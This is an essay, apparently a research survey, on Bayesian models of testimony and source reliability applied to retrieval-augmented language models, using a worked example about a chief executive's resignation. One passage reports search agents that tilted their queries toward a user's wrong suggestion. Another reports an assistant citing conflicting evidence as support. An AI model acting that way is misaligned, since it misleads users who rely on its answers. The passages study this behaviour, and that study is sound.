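# Formal models of testimony as a basis for calibrated abstention in language models

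## Retrieved pages as witnesses

Formal models of testimony use probability to describe how far a person should believe a claim because other people have asserted it. Philosophers and legal scholars developed them for witnesses, and statisticians did similar work on panels of experts. They apply to language models because many of these systems now answer questions from documents that a search engine has just found. A model with five such documents is roughly in the position of a juror who has heard five people tell the same story and must decide how much confidence the repetition deserves, and whether that is enough for a verdict.

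### How a search returns the same thing several times

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever picks the few documents in a collection that best match the user's question. The language model then receives the question and the text of those documents, and writes its answer from them. Developers adopted RAG largely to reduce invented facts. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, points out that the method assumes the model will weigh conflicting documents sensibly.

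Neither step involves counting sources. Standard systems rank documents by semantic similarity alone, meaning how close their content is to the question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) objects that this ignores a document's credibility and its provenance, the record of its origin and what it derives from. The retriever also tends to score each document separately, while the model reads the whole batch at once. If a page matches the question well, a reprint matches equally well, and the retriever returns both. Some retrievers lower the score of a page that overlaps with one already on the list. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods use similarity of wording or meaning as a stand-in for a redundancy that the retriever cannot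 observe.

The collections that models retrieve from are already repetitive. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) names financial reports, legal codes and patents as material in which many documents contain much the same information. News is also repetitive, since newspapers reprint agency stories and titles under one owner share articles. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of the articles in a large English-language sample to a near-copy at another outlet. The repetition also reaches users. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) audited 256 logged answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, the assistant had cited several web addresses that led back to a single origin.

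### Testimony, reports and roots

Philosophers use *testimony* for much more than sworn statements in court, though they disagree about how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives several definitions. Coady's requires, among other things, that the speaker is competent to state the claim truly and is addressing people who need evidence on an unresolved question. Many web pages would fail that test. Lackey separates what a speaker intends from what a hearer can take away, and in the hearer's sense an act of communication is testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it as conveying the information. An article about a falling share price that mentions in passing that the chief executive has left is testimony to the departure in this second sense, whatever the journalist intended. Retrieved pages mostly fit this sense. Whether a language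 model can take anything *reasonably* is a harder question, but the probabilistic models require only the weaker condition that what appears on the page depends to some degree on what happened.

Philosophers have also long disputed whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing them. Reductionists require such reasons. Non-reductionists allow belief by default as long as nothing counts against it. Their critics cite the case of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, and a search engine may return a source much like that. Probabilistic models are closer to reductionism in one practical respect, because the calculation requires a figure for the source's reliability.

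A *report* is a page, article or statement that asserts a claim. Its *root* is the original observation, document or person from which it derives, and many reports can have the same root. A *copy* repeats an earlier report and adds no information about the claim, even if someone has rewritten every sentence. Wittgenstein gives the example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells this example as a warning about double-counting.

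### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

Bayesian reasoning treats belief as a matter of degree, a number between 0 and 1 that changes as evidence comes in. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) contains all the terms at once. Blood at a crime scene matches the defendant's. Before the test, the probability that the defendant had left it was 0.01; this is the *prior*. The same belief can take the form of *odds*, the probability for divided by the probability against, which here are 1 to 99. If the blood is the defendant's, the test is practically certain to show a match. If it is someone else's, there is a 5% chance of a match by coincidence. The match is therefore 1/0.05 = 20 times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, and that figure is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' theorem joins them:

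posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The result is 20 to 99, or a *posterior* probability of about 0.17. Many people would have guessed 0.95, because a coincidence had only a 5% chance. This mistake, known in law as the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

Bayesians have long disagreed about where the prior should come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free of bias, for instance by spreading belief evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. The choice matters for question answering because two systems that read the same pages in the same way can still fall on different sides of the cut-off for answering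 if their priors differ.

### Independence given the truth

Two reports are *independent given the truth* if someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about the second report from seeing the first. Two reporters who phone two different board members, neither aware of the other, come close to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the condition in symbols. With A for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two reports, it is

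P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

together with the matching equation for the case in which A is false. The truth "screens off" each report from the other.

When the condition holds, each report contributes its own likelihood ratio, and the ratios can be multiplied. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this rule to two models that have looked at different evidence about one case. If the condition fails, multiplying can badly distort the result. At the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, the prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the supposed frequencies of six features, including a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible. The product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, in part because the calculation treated the features as independent, although a man with a beard may well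 have a moustache too.

The British case of Sally Clark, whose conviction was also eventually reversed on appeal, is closer to the problem of shared roots. Two of Clark's sons had died in infancy, and a paediatrician put the chance of both deaths being natural at 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, the chance of one such death from natural causes in an affluent family. But a genetic or environmental factor in the family could have raised the risk for both children. A hidden common cause makes it wrong to multiply the probabilities of two deaths as if they were independent, just as a hidden common root does for two reports.

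### Calibration and abstention

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of a hundred answers given with a confidence of 0.9, about ninety should be right. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) measured how far a system can drift from calibration by having language-model agents produce reports from synthetic documents, then combining the reports as if they were independent. The calculated range of plausible values contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same root.

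*Abstention* means declining to answer, or replying that the evidence does not settle the question. When Metales and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a single report of each false claim about an invented person, and allowed the answers True, False and Unsure, it answered Unsure for 89% of the claims. A system can also abstain whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off, but this rule is only as reliable as the confidence figure. For example, if a system assigns 0.95 confidence to claims that are true only 60% of the time, a cut-off of 0.9 will not make it abstain on any of them.

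### Five pages about a resignation

A user asks whether a company's chief executive has resigned. The search returns five pages, all containing news of the resignation. The prior probability of a resignation is 0.2, and each page, taken alone, is correct with probability 0.7. The system should answer only if the posterior is above 0.9, a cut-off that reflects how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

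The 0.7 is a page's reliability. If the executive has resigned, a page has a 0.7 chance of reporting the resignation and a 0.3 chance of denying it. If the executive is still in the job, the page has a 0.3 chance of reporting a resignation anyway. Reading 0.7 as the probability of a resignation once one page has reported it would again be the prosecutor's fallacy, because that probability also depends on the prior.

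The set-up also assumes that every page reports one of the two answers, when in practice many say nothing either way. Newspapers seldom print an article to say that a chief executive has stayed in the job, so real coverage is skewed towards departures. The simplification keeps the arithmetic short, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses it too, in test cases where each report matches the true state with probability 0.65. The paper holds that probability fixed while raising the correlation between reports from one source from 0 (the reports go wrong independently) to 1 (they are always right or wrong together). Likewise, the five pages can each have a reliability of 0.7 with any amount of dependence among them.

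The prior odds that the executive has resigned are 1 to 4, and the cut-off is 9 to 1. The five pages together would therefore have to be more than 36 times as probable given that the executive has resigned as given that the executive has not.

Suppose the five pages could have come about in two ways. In one, five reporters each found their own contact at the company and wrote up what they heard. In the other, one reporter at a news agency spoke to one contact, and four other outlets ran the agency's story with new headlines. How much confidence do the five pages justify, and does the answer depend on whether they all trace back to the same contact?

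### Agreement, independence and truth

Anyone can confirm that the five pages agree by reading them. Whether they are independent depends on how they were produced, which reading them may not reveal, and the truth of the claim depends on what happened at the company. It is easy to assume that because the pages agree, they must be independent or the claim must be true.

The wording of reports is a poor guide to whether they are independent. Bara describes three analysts who predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, one from bank payment data and one from interviews with suppliers. Bara contrasts them with three others whose detailed and quite different arguments all rely on the same credit-rating report. The second group may well sound more varied. Separate evidence can also lead to nearly identical reports. Reports that share a source are not always copies, since two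 analysts can draw different facts from the same accounts. The second report then adds something, though less than a new source might.

The absence of copying does not establish independence either. Metales and colleagues set aside a category they call collusion, in which distinct outlets coordinate on a false claim without copying one another. They also distinguish textual similarity from derivation, and both from separate news-gathering and truth. Their software measures similarity and estimates derivation, but it cannot establish whether outlets gathered the news separately or whether a claim is true.

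Independent pages also tend to agree, even though only the event connects them. In the running example, the chance that a given page will report a resignation is initially 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. Once one page has reported it, the chance that a second, independent page will too rises to about 0.45, because the first report is some evidence of a resignation, and a real resignation makes further reports more likely. We should therefore expect some agreement under both histories.

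Statements that agree can also be false. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together, have long faced the isolation objection. Agreement is a relation among statements, so it is unclear how it could be evidence about the world outside them. A companion objection is that another set of statements can be just as coherent and contradict the first. A second search might return five pages that agree just as perfectly that the executive is staying. Independent sources don't guarantee truth either, since five reporters with five separate contacts can all be wrong.

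A true answer can also rest on bad evidence. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with four search sessions that all end in the same correct answer, 1945, and so all get full marks on a test of correctness. In the first, the citations trace back to two independent original sources. In the second, three citations trace back to the same one. In the third, the assistant retrieved conflicting evidence and ignored it, and in the fourth, it cited the conflicting evidence as support.

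A shared root doesn't suggest that a claim is false. If the company announced the resignation in a regulatory filing and five newspapers copied it, the filing is their shared root, and it is probably better evidence than five reporters' separate conversations with people who may not have known.

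## How one report should change belief when the source may be unreliable

Suppose the search had returned only one of the five pages, with reliability 0.7. The page's report that the chief executive has resigned has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 2.33 to 4, a probability of 0.37.

So a resignation can still be less likely than not after a page that is right 70% of the time reports it. To pass the 0.9 cut-off on its own, a page would need a likelihood ratio above 36, which means a reliability above 0.973. Nobody has measured how reliable most web pages are.

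### What goes into a reliability of 0.7

A likelihood ratio compares how often the source reports an event that has happened with how often it reports one that hasn't. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) uses a new pregnancy test as an example. The makers try it on many women, wait to see who turns out to be pregnant, and record the rates of true and false positives. The running example needs only one number because it assumes that the page is wrong equally often whether or not the event has happened.

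Many sources make one kind of error more often than the other. A trade newsletter might report 95% of real resignations, but also report a resignation in 55% of the cases where the executive is staying. If the two cases are equally common, the newsletter is right 70% of the time, just like the page. Yet its report of a resignation has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.55, or 1.73, and raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.30. A denial would be far more informative, since it is nine times as probable when the executive is staying as when the executive is resigning.

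For this reason some theorists divide reliability into veracity, bias and accuracy. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) cites the work of David Schum, among others, for this division. Roughly, veracity is whether sources report what they believe. A company spokesman who knows about the resignation and denies it fails on veracity. Accuracy is whether sources' beliefs match what happened, so an employee who saw the executive clearing a desk and drew the wrong conclusion fails on accuracy. Bias is a tendency to give one kind of report whatever happened, as with the newsletter.

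Schum also separated the claim, the evidence for it and the report of that evidence, which suits journalism well. Suppose a contact inside the company is right with probability 0.75, and the reporter correctly passes on what the contact said with probability 0.9. If the executive has resigned, the page reports it with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The first term covers the case where both are right, and the second covers the case where their errors cancel out. A page could have the reliability in the running example for this reason. A reporter who made no errors would raise it only to 0.75, because the contact would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

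### A truth-teller or a randomiser

All of this assumes the hearer knows how reliable the source is. In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model for a hearer who doesn't. The source is either a truth-teller, who always reports correctly, or a randomiser, who says yes with probability *a* regardless of the facts. The hearer gives the claim a prior probability *h* and thinks the source is a truth-teller with probability *p*, which is what "reliability" means in this model. The model also assumes that whether the source is a truth-teller is independent of whether the claim is true.

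If the claim is true, a yes can come from a truth-teller, or from a randomiser who happens to say yes. If it is false, only the randomiser can produce one:

P(yes | true) = p + a(1 − p)

P(yes | false) = a(1 − p)

Bayes' theorem weights the first by *h* and the second by 1 − *h*, which gives the posterior probability of the claim:

P(true | yes) = h(p + a(1 − p)) / [h(p + a(1 − p)) + (1 − h)a(1 − p)]

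The denominator is the total probability of a yes, and it simplifies to hp + a(1 − p). Only one route to a yes runs through a truth-teller, namely that the source is one and the claim is true, with probability *hp*. Trust after the report is therefore

P(truth-teller | yes) = hp / [hp + a(1 − p)]

With *p* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.5, the source says yes with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. These are the figures for the page about the resignation, so the posterior is again 0.37. In this model, trust in the page also drops, from 0.4 to 0.08/0.38, or 0.21. A truth-teller was unlikely to say yes because a resignation was already unlikely, whereas a randomiser says yes half the time regardless.

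Rearranging the last formula shows that trust rises whenever *h* is greater than *a*, that is, when the claim is more probable than a yes from a randomiser. If randomisers almost never say yes (*a* = 0.1), the same report of a resignation raises trust to 0.57 and the probability of the resignation to 0.66. If they nearly always do (*a* = 0.9), trust falls to 0.13 and the probability reaches only 0.30. The result depends heavily on *a*, so anyone who applies the model to web pages has to decide how likely an unreliable page would be to make the same claim.

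Real sources don't report at random, but Merdes and colleagues defend the randomiser as a minimal model for hearers who have no idea how an unreliable source produces its reports. The assumption that a truth-teller never makes a mistake is more awkward. After a single error, however small, a newspaper must be treated as a randomiser, and its next report should not change the hearer's belief at all.

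### A whole range of reliabilities

Erik Olsson's model, published in 2011, removes that restriction. Reliability is again the probability of reporting correctly, now written *x*, and it can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. At 1 the source is always right, at 0.5 its reports are no better than coin tosses, and at 0 it is a systematic liar. The hearer spreads belief over all these values in a distribution τ(x), whose mean is *m*. Since a source with reliability *x* says yes with probability *x* if the claim is true and 1 − *x* if it is false, a yes leads to two updates:

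P(true | yes) = mh / [mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

new τ(x) = τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

Only the source's average reliability affects how much a single report should change belief in the claim. A hearer who is sure that the page is right 70% of the time and one who expects 70% but is very uncertain should both end with a belief of 0.37. The hearer's trust in the page is updated by reweighting each possible reliability by how well it would have predicted the page's "yes". How much that trust changes depends on how spread out the hearer's initial distribution over reliabilities was.

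The table compares the two models on claims that vary in plausibility. For Olsson's model, it starts from a Beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3. Beta distributions are a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. This one has a mean of 0.7 and is roughly equivalent to having checked ten reports and found seven right.

| Prior probability of the claim | Probability after one yes | Trust, Bovens–Hartmann (before: 0.40) | Mean reliability, Olsson (before: 0.70) |
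|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

In every row, the report raises belief in the claim. Trust in the source falls when the claim is implausible and rises when it is plausible. The models differ sharply in the size of these changes. After a claim with a prior of 0.01, the Bovens–Hartmann hearer has almost concluded that the source is unreliable, while the Olsson hearer allows that an ordinary source may have made a mistake.

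Ordinary people seem to reason in this direction too. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) attributed expected and unexpected claims to different speakers. For example, a clinical nurse specialist might recommend valium for a severe cough, or a drug addict might recommend plenty to drink. Participants revised their trust in the speaker according to how expected the claim was, and gave more weight to claims from speakers they trusted.

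In Olsson's model, a report that a claim is true lowers the claim's probability if the source's mean reliability is below 0.5. Language models don't necessarily follow this logic. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen and Gemma models on four-choice questions, with a hint from a predictor whose accuracy was stated. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its hint should change nothing, and a less accurate one should push the model away from the suggested answer. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was zero. They did move away when told outright that the suggested answer was wrong, so they seem to have failed to use the accuracy figure correctly.

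### Why reports alone do not reveal who is reliable

Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test whether a hearer who starts with a rough guess about a source can refine it just by listening to that source. They extended earlier work on Olsson's model in Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*. A simulated agent received ten reports in a row from one source and updated both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source after each. The researchers varied the base rate at which the claim was true and the source's actual reliability, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 441 combinations a thousand times. They scored the final belief by its squared distance from the truth.

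The comparison also included an agent that always assumed a reliability of 0.66 and an ideal agent that knew the true reliability. When the agents started with a belief of 0.5, both learning models ended up about as accurate as the agent with the fixed assumption. None of these three did well when sources were usually wrong, although Olsson's model can represent such sources.

In the first two steps of one run, a source that always lies reports twice that a false claim is true. The Olsson agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in the claim and a mean trust of 0.67 in the source. After the first report, belief rises to 0.67, but trust doesn't change because the agent had no opinion to compare the report with. After the second, belief rises to 0.80, and trust rises to 0.70 because the report matches an opinion the agent got from the same source. Starting with a neutral trust of 0.5 doesn't solve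 the problem, because reports then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and belief never changes.

In a second experiment the agents knew the base rate and used it as their prior, which let them check the source against independent information. Where the base rate was close to 0 or 1, the Olsson agent's trust approached the source's true reliability. It also beat the other two agents on sources that were usually wrong, though large errors remained. But with a very reliable source and an extreme base rate, it did worse than the other agents and worse than it had without the base rate, because its expectations had become so strong that it nearly ignored the reports.

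Part of the trouble comes from updating one report at a time. Suppose a source with the Bovens–Hartmann figures above first reports the resignation and then denies it. No truth-teller can do both, so trust should fall to zero and belief should return to 0.2. An agent that updates step by step instead ends with a belief of 0.28 and a trust of 0.25. Its trust rises from 0.21 at the second step because it still thinks a resignation less likely than not, and so finds the denial plausible. If the denial comes first, the final belief is 0.25, although the order of the two reports shouldn't matter.

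The remedy is to keep every report from the source and evaluate them all together. Merdes and colleagues agree that this is the correct Bayesian procedure, but object that the hearer's initial assumptions about reliability then continue to affect the result, however many reports arrive. Their objection holds in Olsson's model. With the starting distribution from Merdes and colleagues' simulations, a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1, ten yeses evaluated together have a likelihood ratio of just 11, whereas multiplying ten separate ratios of 2 would give 1,024. An unbroken run of yeses is expected both from an honest source if the claim is true and from a dedicated liar if it is false, and only the hearer's initial assumption that liars are rarer favors the first explanation.

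Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of learning a source's reliability without a record of its past successes. The simulations involve only one yes-or-no claim and one source, and a richer setting might offer more to check reports against. But the circularity would remain wherever the only check on a report is a belief that came from the same source.

Judging sources by plausibility may also polarize a group. In the networks that Hahn and colleagues simulated in 2024, agents who revised their trust this way were about as accurate as those who kept it fixed, but more likely to split into camps holding opposite views with near certainty. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, trace such splits to agents who come to treat the other side's reports as evidence for their own view. But they also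 found that communicating agents who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first.

We can estimate a source's reliability by comparing its reports with outcomes established independently, as the makers of the pregnancy test did. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) does this with a distribution over each source's reliability that starts flat and is updated as reports are checked. Under such a scheme, an unknown source has a mean reliability of 0.5, so its report leaves belief unchanged. After seven correct reports and three wrong ones, the mean is 8/12 and the next report has a likelihood ratio of 2.

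A synthetic test in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) suggests how much Bayesian updating depends on accurate reliability figures. The test required working out the current value of a fact from contradictory observations. Bayesian updating scored 67.1 when it assigned every observation the same reliability, which was worse than the 73.5 for simply believing the latest one. It scored 100 when the figures reflected how trustworthy each source really was. Web search rarely supplies such figures, and how retrieval systems might estimate them is a separate problem.

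### When the search favours a yes

A search engine picked the page, but the calculation so far treats it as if it had turned up by chance. If the choice depended on what the page reports, a reliability of 0.7 no longer implies a likelihood ratio of 2.33.

Suppose five pages discuss the executive's position, each with a reliability of 0.7 and with unrelated errors, and the system reads only the top result. If the search ranking doesn't depend on which answer a page gives, the earlier calculation still holds. But suppose the query is "chief executive resigns", and the search puts a page reporting a resignation on top whenever there is one. The top result will then report a resignation unless all five pages deny it, so the probability of such a report is 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998 if the executive has resigned and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 if not. The likelihood ratio is 1.20, and the report raises the probability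 of a resignation from 0.2 to 0.23 instead of 0.37. With ten pages, the probability would hardly change. A denial at the top would mean that all five pages denied the resignation, which is about 69 times as probable if the executive is still in the job.

Here the search introduces the same bias that the newsletter had. Even a perfect record of the newspaper's past accuracy would not reveal it. A system would need to know how the page was chosen and what the alternatives were.

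People introduce some of this bias themselves. *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* combines a survey, human labelling of search results and an analysis of search logs, all on yes-or-no health questions. Searchers favoured positive information over negative more than physicians' consensus answers warranted, and the search engine added further bias.

Retrievers built on language models can also favour an answer that the user never mentioned. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they contained. In all eight retrievers they tested, the more strongly the underlying model expected one answer, the more the retriever favoured the sentence containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The sentences were short and artificial, and the researchers used only cases where the model already had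 a preference, so the size of the effect in ordinary searches is uncertain. For recent news, however, this bias could favour a wrong answer. If a user asks who runs a company, a retriever whose model learned the old chief executive's name might favour pages that still give it.

An agent that writes its own queries may also bias the evidence it finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents search small collections of invented documents that gave equal support to a right and a wrong answer. In some trials the user suggested the wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of trials in which the search found any evidence against the suggestion fell by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol the drops were 41.0 and 42.0 points. Most other models found the opposing evidence about as often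 as before, and three of Anthropic's Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Luna often repeated the suggested name in its queries, and because the search tool ranked documents by keyword, this could tilt the results toward the suggestion.

Slanted evidence does not always change a fact-checking system's verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested a system that has a language model write an imaginary article about a claim, then searches for text resembling it. They had the model write articles supporting the claim and articles refuting it. The two searches returned largely different documents, with an overlap of 0.42 where 1 means identical sets, yet the final verdicts stayed much the same. Perhaps either set of documents was enough to settle most claims. But the standard version of the system answered "Not Enough Evidence" for only 2.4% of claims,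 so the verdicts may also have been stable because the system would give a definite verdict on almost any evidence.

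## When agreement between independent reports supports a claim

Suppose the five pages come from five reporters who each found their own contact. Their reports are then independent given whether the claim is true, so their likelihood ratios multiply. Five ratios of 2.33 give a combined ratio of about 69.

The same multiplication works for any number of reports. For *n* agreeing reports, each with reliability *r*, and a prior *h*,

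P(true | n reports) = h / [h + (1 − h)((1 − r)/r)ⁿ]

Bovens and Hartmann derive an equivalent formula in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, as the special case in which all sources assert the same thing. In the running example, each further report multiplies the second term of the denominator by (1 − r)/r, which is 3/7.

| Agreeing independent pages | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a resignation |
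|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 69.2 | 0.95 |

The system needs a likelihood ratio above 36 to answer, so it should abstain when four pages agree and answer when five do. A denial cancels one report, so if four pages report the resignation and a fifth denies it, the probability is 0.76, the same as with three agreeing pages.

These figures depend heavily on how reliable the pages are. If each page were right only 55% of the time, five agreeing pages would raise the probability to 0.41, and the system would need eighteen to pass the cut-off.

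### Surprise and the number of possible answers

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, their agreement makes it highly probable, even though each account alone is weak evidence and the story may have been improbable to begin with. Witnesses who were mistaken would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

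How surprising it would be for two independent witnesses to give the same wrong answer depends on how many wrong answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong witnesses always agree. Suppose an executive has definitely left, and the user asks which of ten equally likely candidates will take over. Each page names the right person with probability 0.7, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. A single page naming a candidate raises that candidate's probability from 0.1 to 0.7. One equally reliable report on a yes-or-no question with even odds also gives 0.7, so the number of possible answers makes no difference after only one report.

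When a second page agrees with the first, the posterior differs between the two cases. In each case, both pages are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. On the yes-or-no question, two wrong pages always agree, so the posterior is 0.49/0.58, or 0.84. With ten possible answers, two wrong pages name the same person only a ninth of the time. This reduces the probability of a mistaken agreement to 0.01 and raises the posterior to 0.49/0.50, or 0.98, which passes the 0.9 cut-off.

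Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, illustrates the same point with a robbery. Two witnesses say that Steve did it, while two others say that it was Steve, Martin or David. Each pair agrees completely, but the agreement on Steve alone is more striking because it is more specific.

The calculation for ten candidates assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, and they often aren't. If everyone expects the finance director to get the job, reporters with bad information may guess the finance director. Suppose that when someone else has been chosen, half of the wrong pages name the finance director. Two pages that name the finance director then raise the probability that the director was chosen from 0.1 to only 0.71. The errors are still independent given the truth, but wrong pages agree by chance more often because their errors are concentrated on one answer. The number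 of answers a mistaken source might plausibly give therefore matters more than the number of possible answers.

### Too odd not to be true

In the running example, the pages have the same likelihood ratio whatever the prior, so a less plausible claim always ends up less credible. In *Testimony*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) discuss cases where the order reverses, so that an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses ends up more credible than a more plausible one would have. They call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

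It can arise in the model of truth-tellers and randomisers if randomisers seldom make implausible claims. Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, describe a line-up of equally likely suspects, one of whom is called Forbes. A witness who saw nothing and picks at random will name Forbes with a probability equal to the prior probability that Forbes is guilty. In the earlier notation, *a* equals *h*, and the likelihood ratio of one report is

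1 + p / [(1 − p)h]

This grows as the claim becomes less plausible. The table uses the earlier value of *p*, a 0.4 chance that a source is a truth-teller, and assumes that one source being a truth-teller doesn't change the chance that the other is. The last column shows what happens if randomisers instead say yes half the time regardless of the claim.

| Prior probability | After one report | After two reports | After two, if randomisers say yes half the time |
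|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

With two agreeing reports, a claim with a prior of 0.01 ends up more probable than one with a prior of 0.8. A low prior counts against the claim once, but the low probability of reporting it by chance counts in its favour once for each witness. With one witness, the claim with the higher prior remains more probable. With two, lowering the prior raises the final probability once the prior is below p/(1 + p), which is 0.29 here. Above that point, a higher prior still gives a higher final probability.

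The reversal thus requires at least two independent reports, from sources whose chance of being truth-tellers doesn't depend on what they report. Above all, unreliable sources must be less likely to make implausible claims than plausible ones. A witness at a line-up may meet this last condition. A website that invents stories to attract readers probably doesn't, because startling claims attract more readers. If two such sites report that the chief executive has been arrested, the claim's implausibility is no reason to believe them.

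### Agreement among worthless reports

Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility for agreement to have any effect. In 1985 Laurence BonJour, who was then defending coherentism, replied that the witnesses needed none. He argued that if they were independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation.

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that this is impossible on a natural reading of BonJour's terms. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ two reports of it. Suppose that neither report alone changes the probability of A, and that the reports are independent given the truth. Then

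P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A)

A report that leaves belief unchanged must be equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports together also have a ratio of 1 and leave belief unchanged. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, gives the example of two witnesses, Tim and Tam, who each flip a coin to decide whether to report an event. Both coins land heads and both witnesses report the event, but their agreement is no evidence that it happened.

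Olsson's 2002 paper extends the proof to witnesses who report different things. Helen says that Robert has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. These claims support each other, but if neither report alone changes the probability of its own claim, the two reports together don't change the probability that both claims are true. Bovens and Hartmann's formula gives the same result for sources that are equally likely to assert something whether it is true or false.

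BonJour might answer that agreement can show that the witnesses are truth-tellers. Olsson also considered hearers who allow for this, and *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) sets out the argument in full. Suppose the hearer gives the claim a prior probability of *h* and gives the witness a probability *p* of being a truth-teller. If randomisers name each suspect with that suspect's prior probability, a single report raises the hearer's belief in the claim from *h* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*. That equals *h* only if *p* is zero or the hearer was already certain of the claim. A hearer who is uncertain of the claim and unmoved by one witness must therefore be certain that the witnesses are randomisers, and no amount of agreement can change that.

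For retrieval, the result means that finding more pages can't make up for knowing nothing about them. If a system gives every unknown site an average reliability of 0.5 and treats the sites as independent, the probability of the resignation should stay at 0.2 even after a hundred of them report it.

### Four attempts to escape

Poston's paper on explanatory coherence uses Paul Thagard's ECHO model instead of probabilities. ECHO scores each combination of accepted and rejected claims. A combination earns a point when it accepts two claims, one of which helps explain the other, or when it accepts one of two conflicting claims and rejects the other. With a single witness, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain the report equally well and tie at 2 points each. With two witnesses, the model must also account for the match between their reports and the fact that nobody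 has observed any contact between them. The combination in which both witnesses are truthful and independent gets the highest score, 12.

This fits BonJour's intuition, but by only one point. On the same count, the story in which two misleading witnesses colluded scores 11. It misses the point for explaining why nobody observed any contact between them, and without that item the two stories tie. Web pages seldom disclose their copying, so that point would mean little for them. ECHO doesn't contradict the theorem either, because its scores aren't probabilities. Poston accepts that once the reports agree, the assumption that each has no credibility is false.

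In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston argues that agreement can change how people interpret evidence they already have. Poston saw an odd shadow in his young son's bedroom. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his sister said the same while playing with him. Poston had dismissed each event as a trick of the light or a game, but together they prompted a search that turned up a snake.

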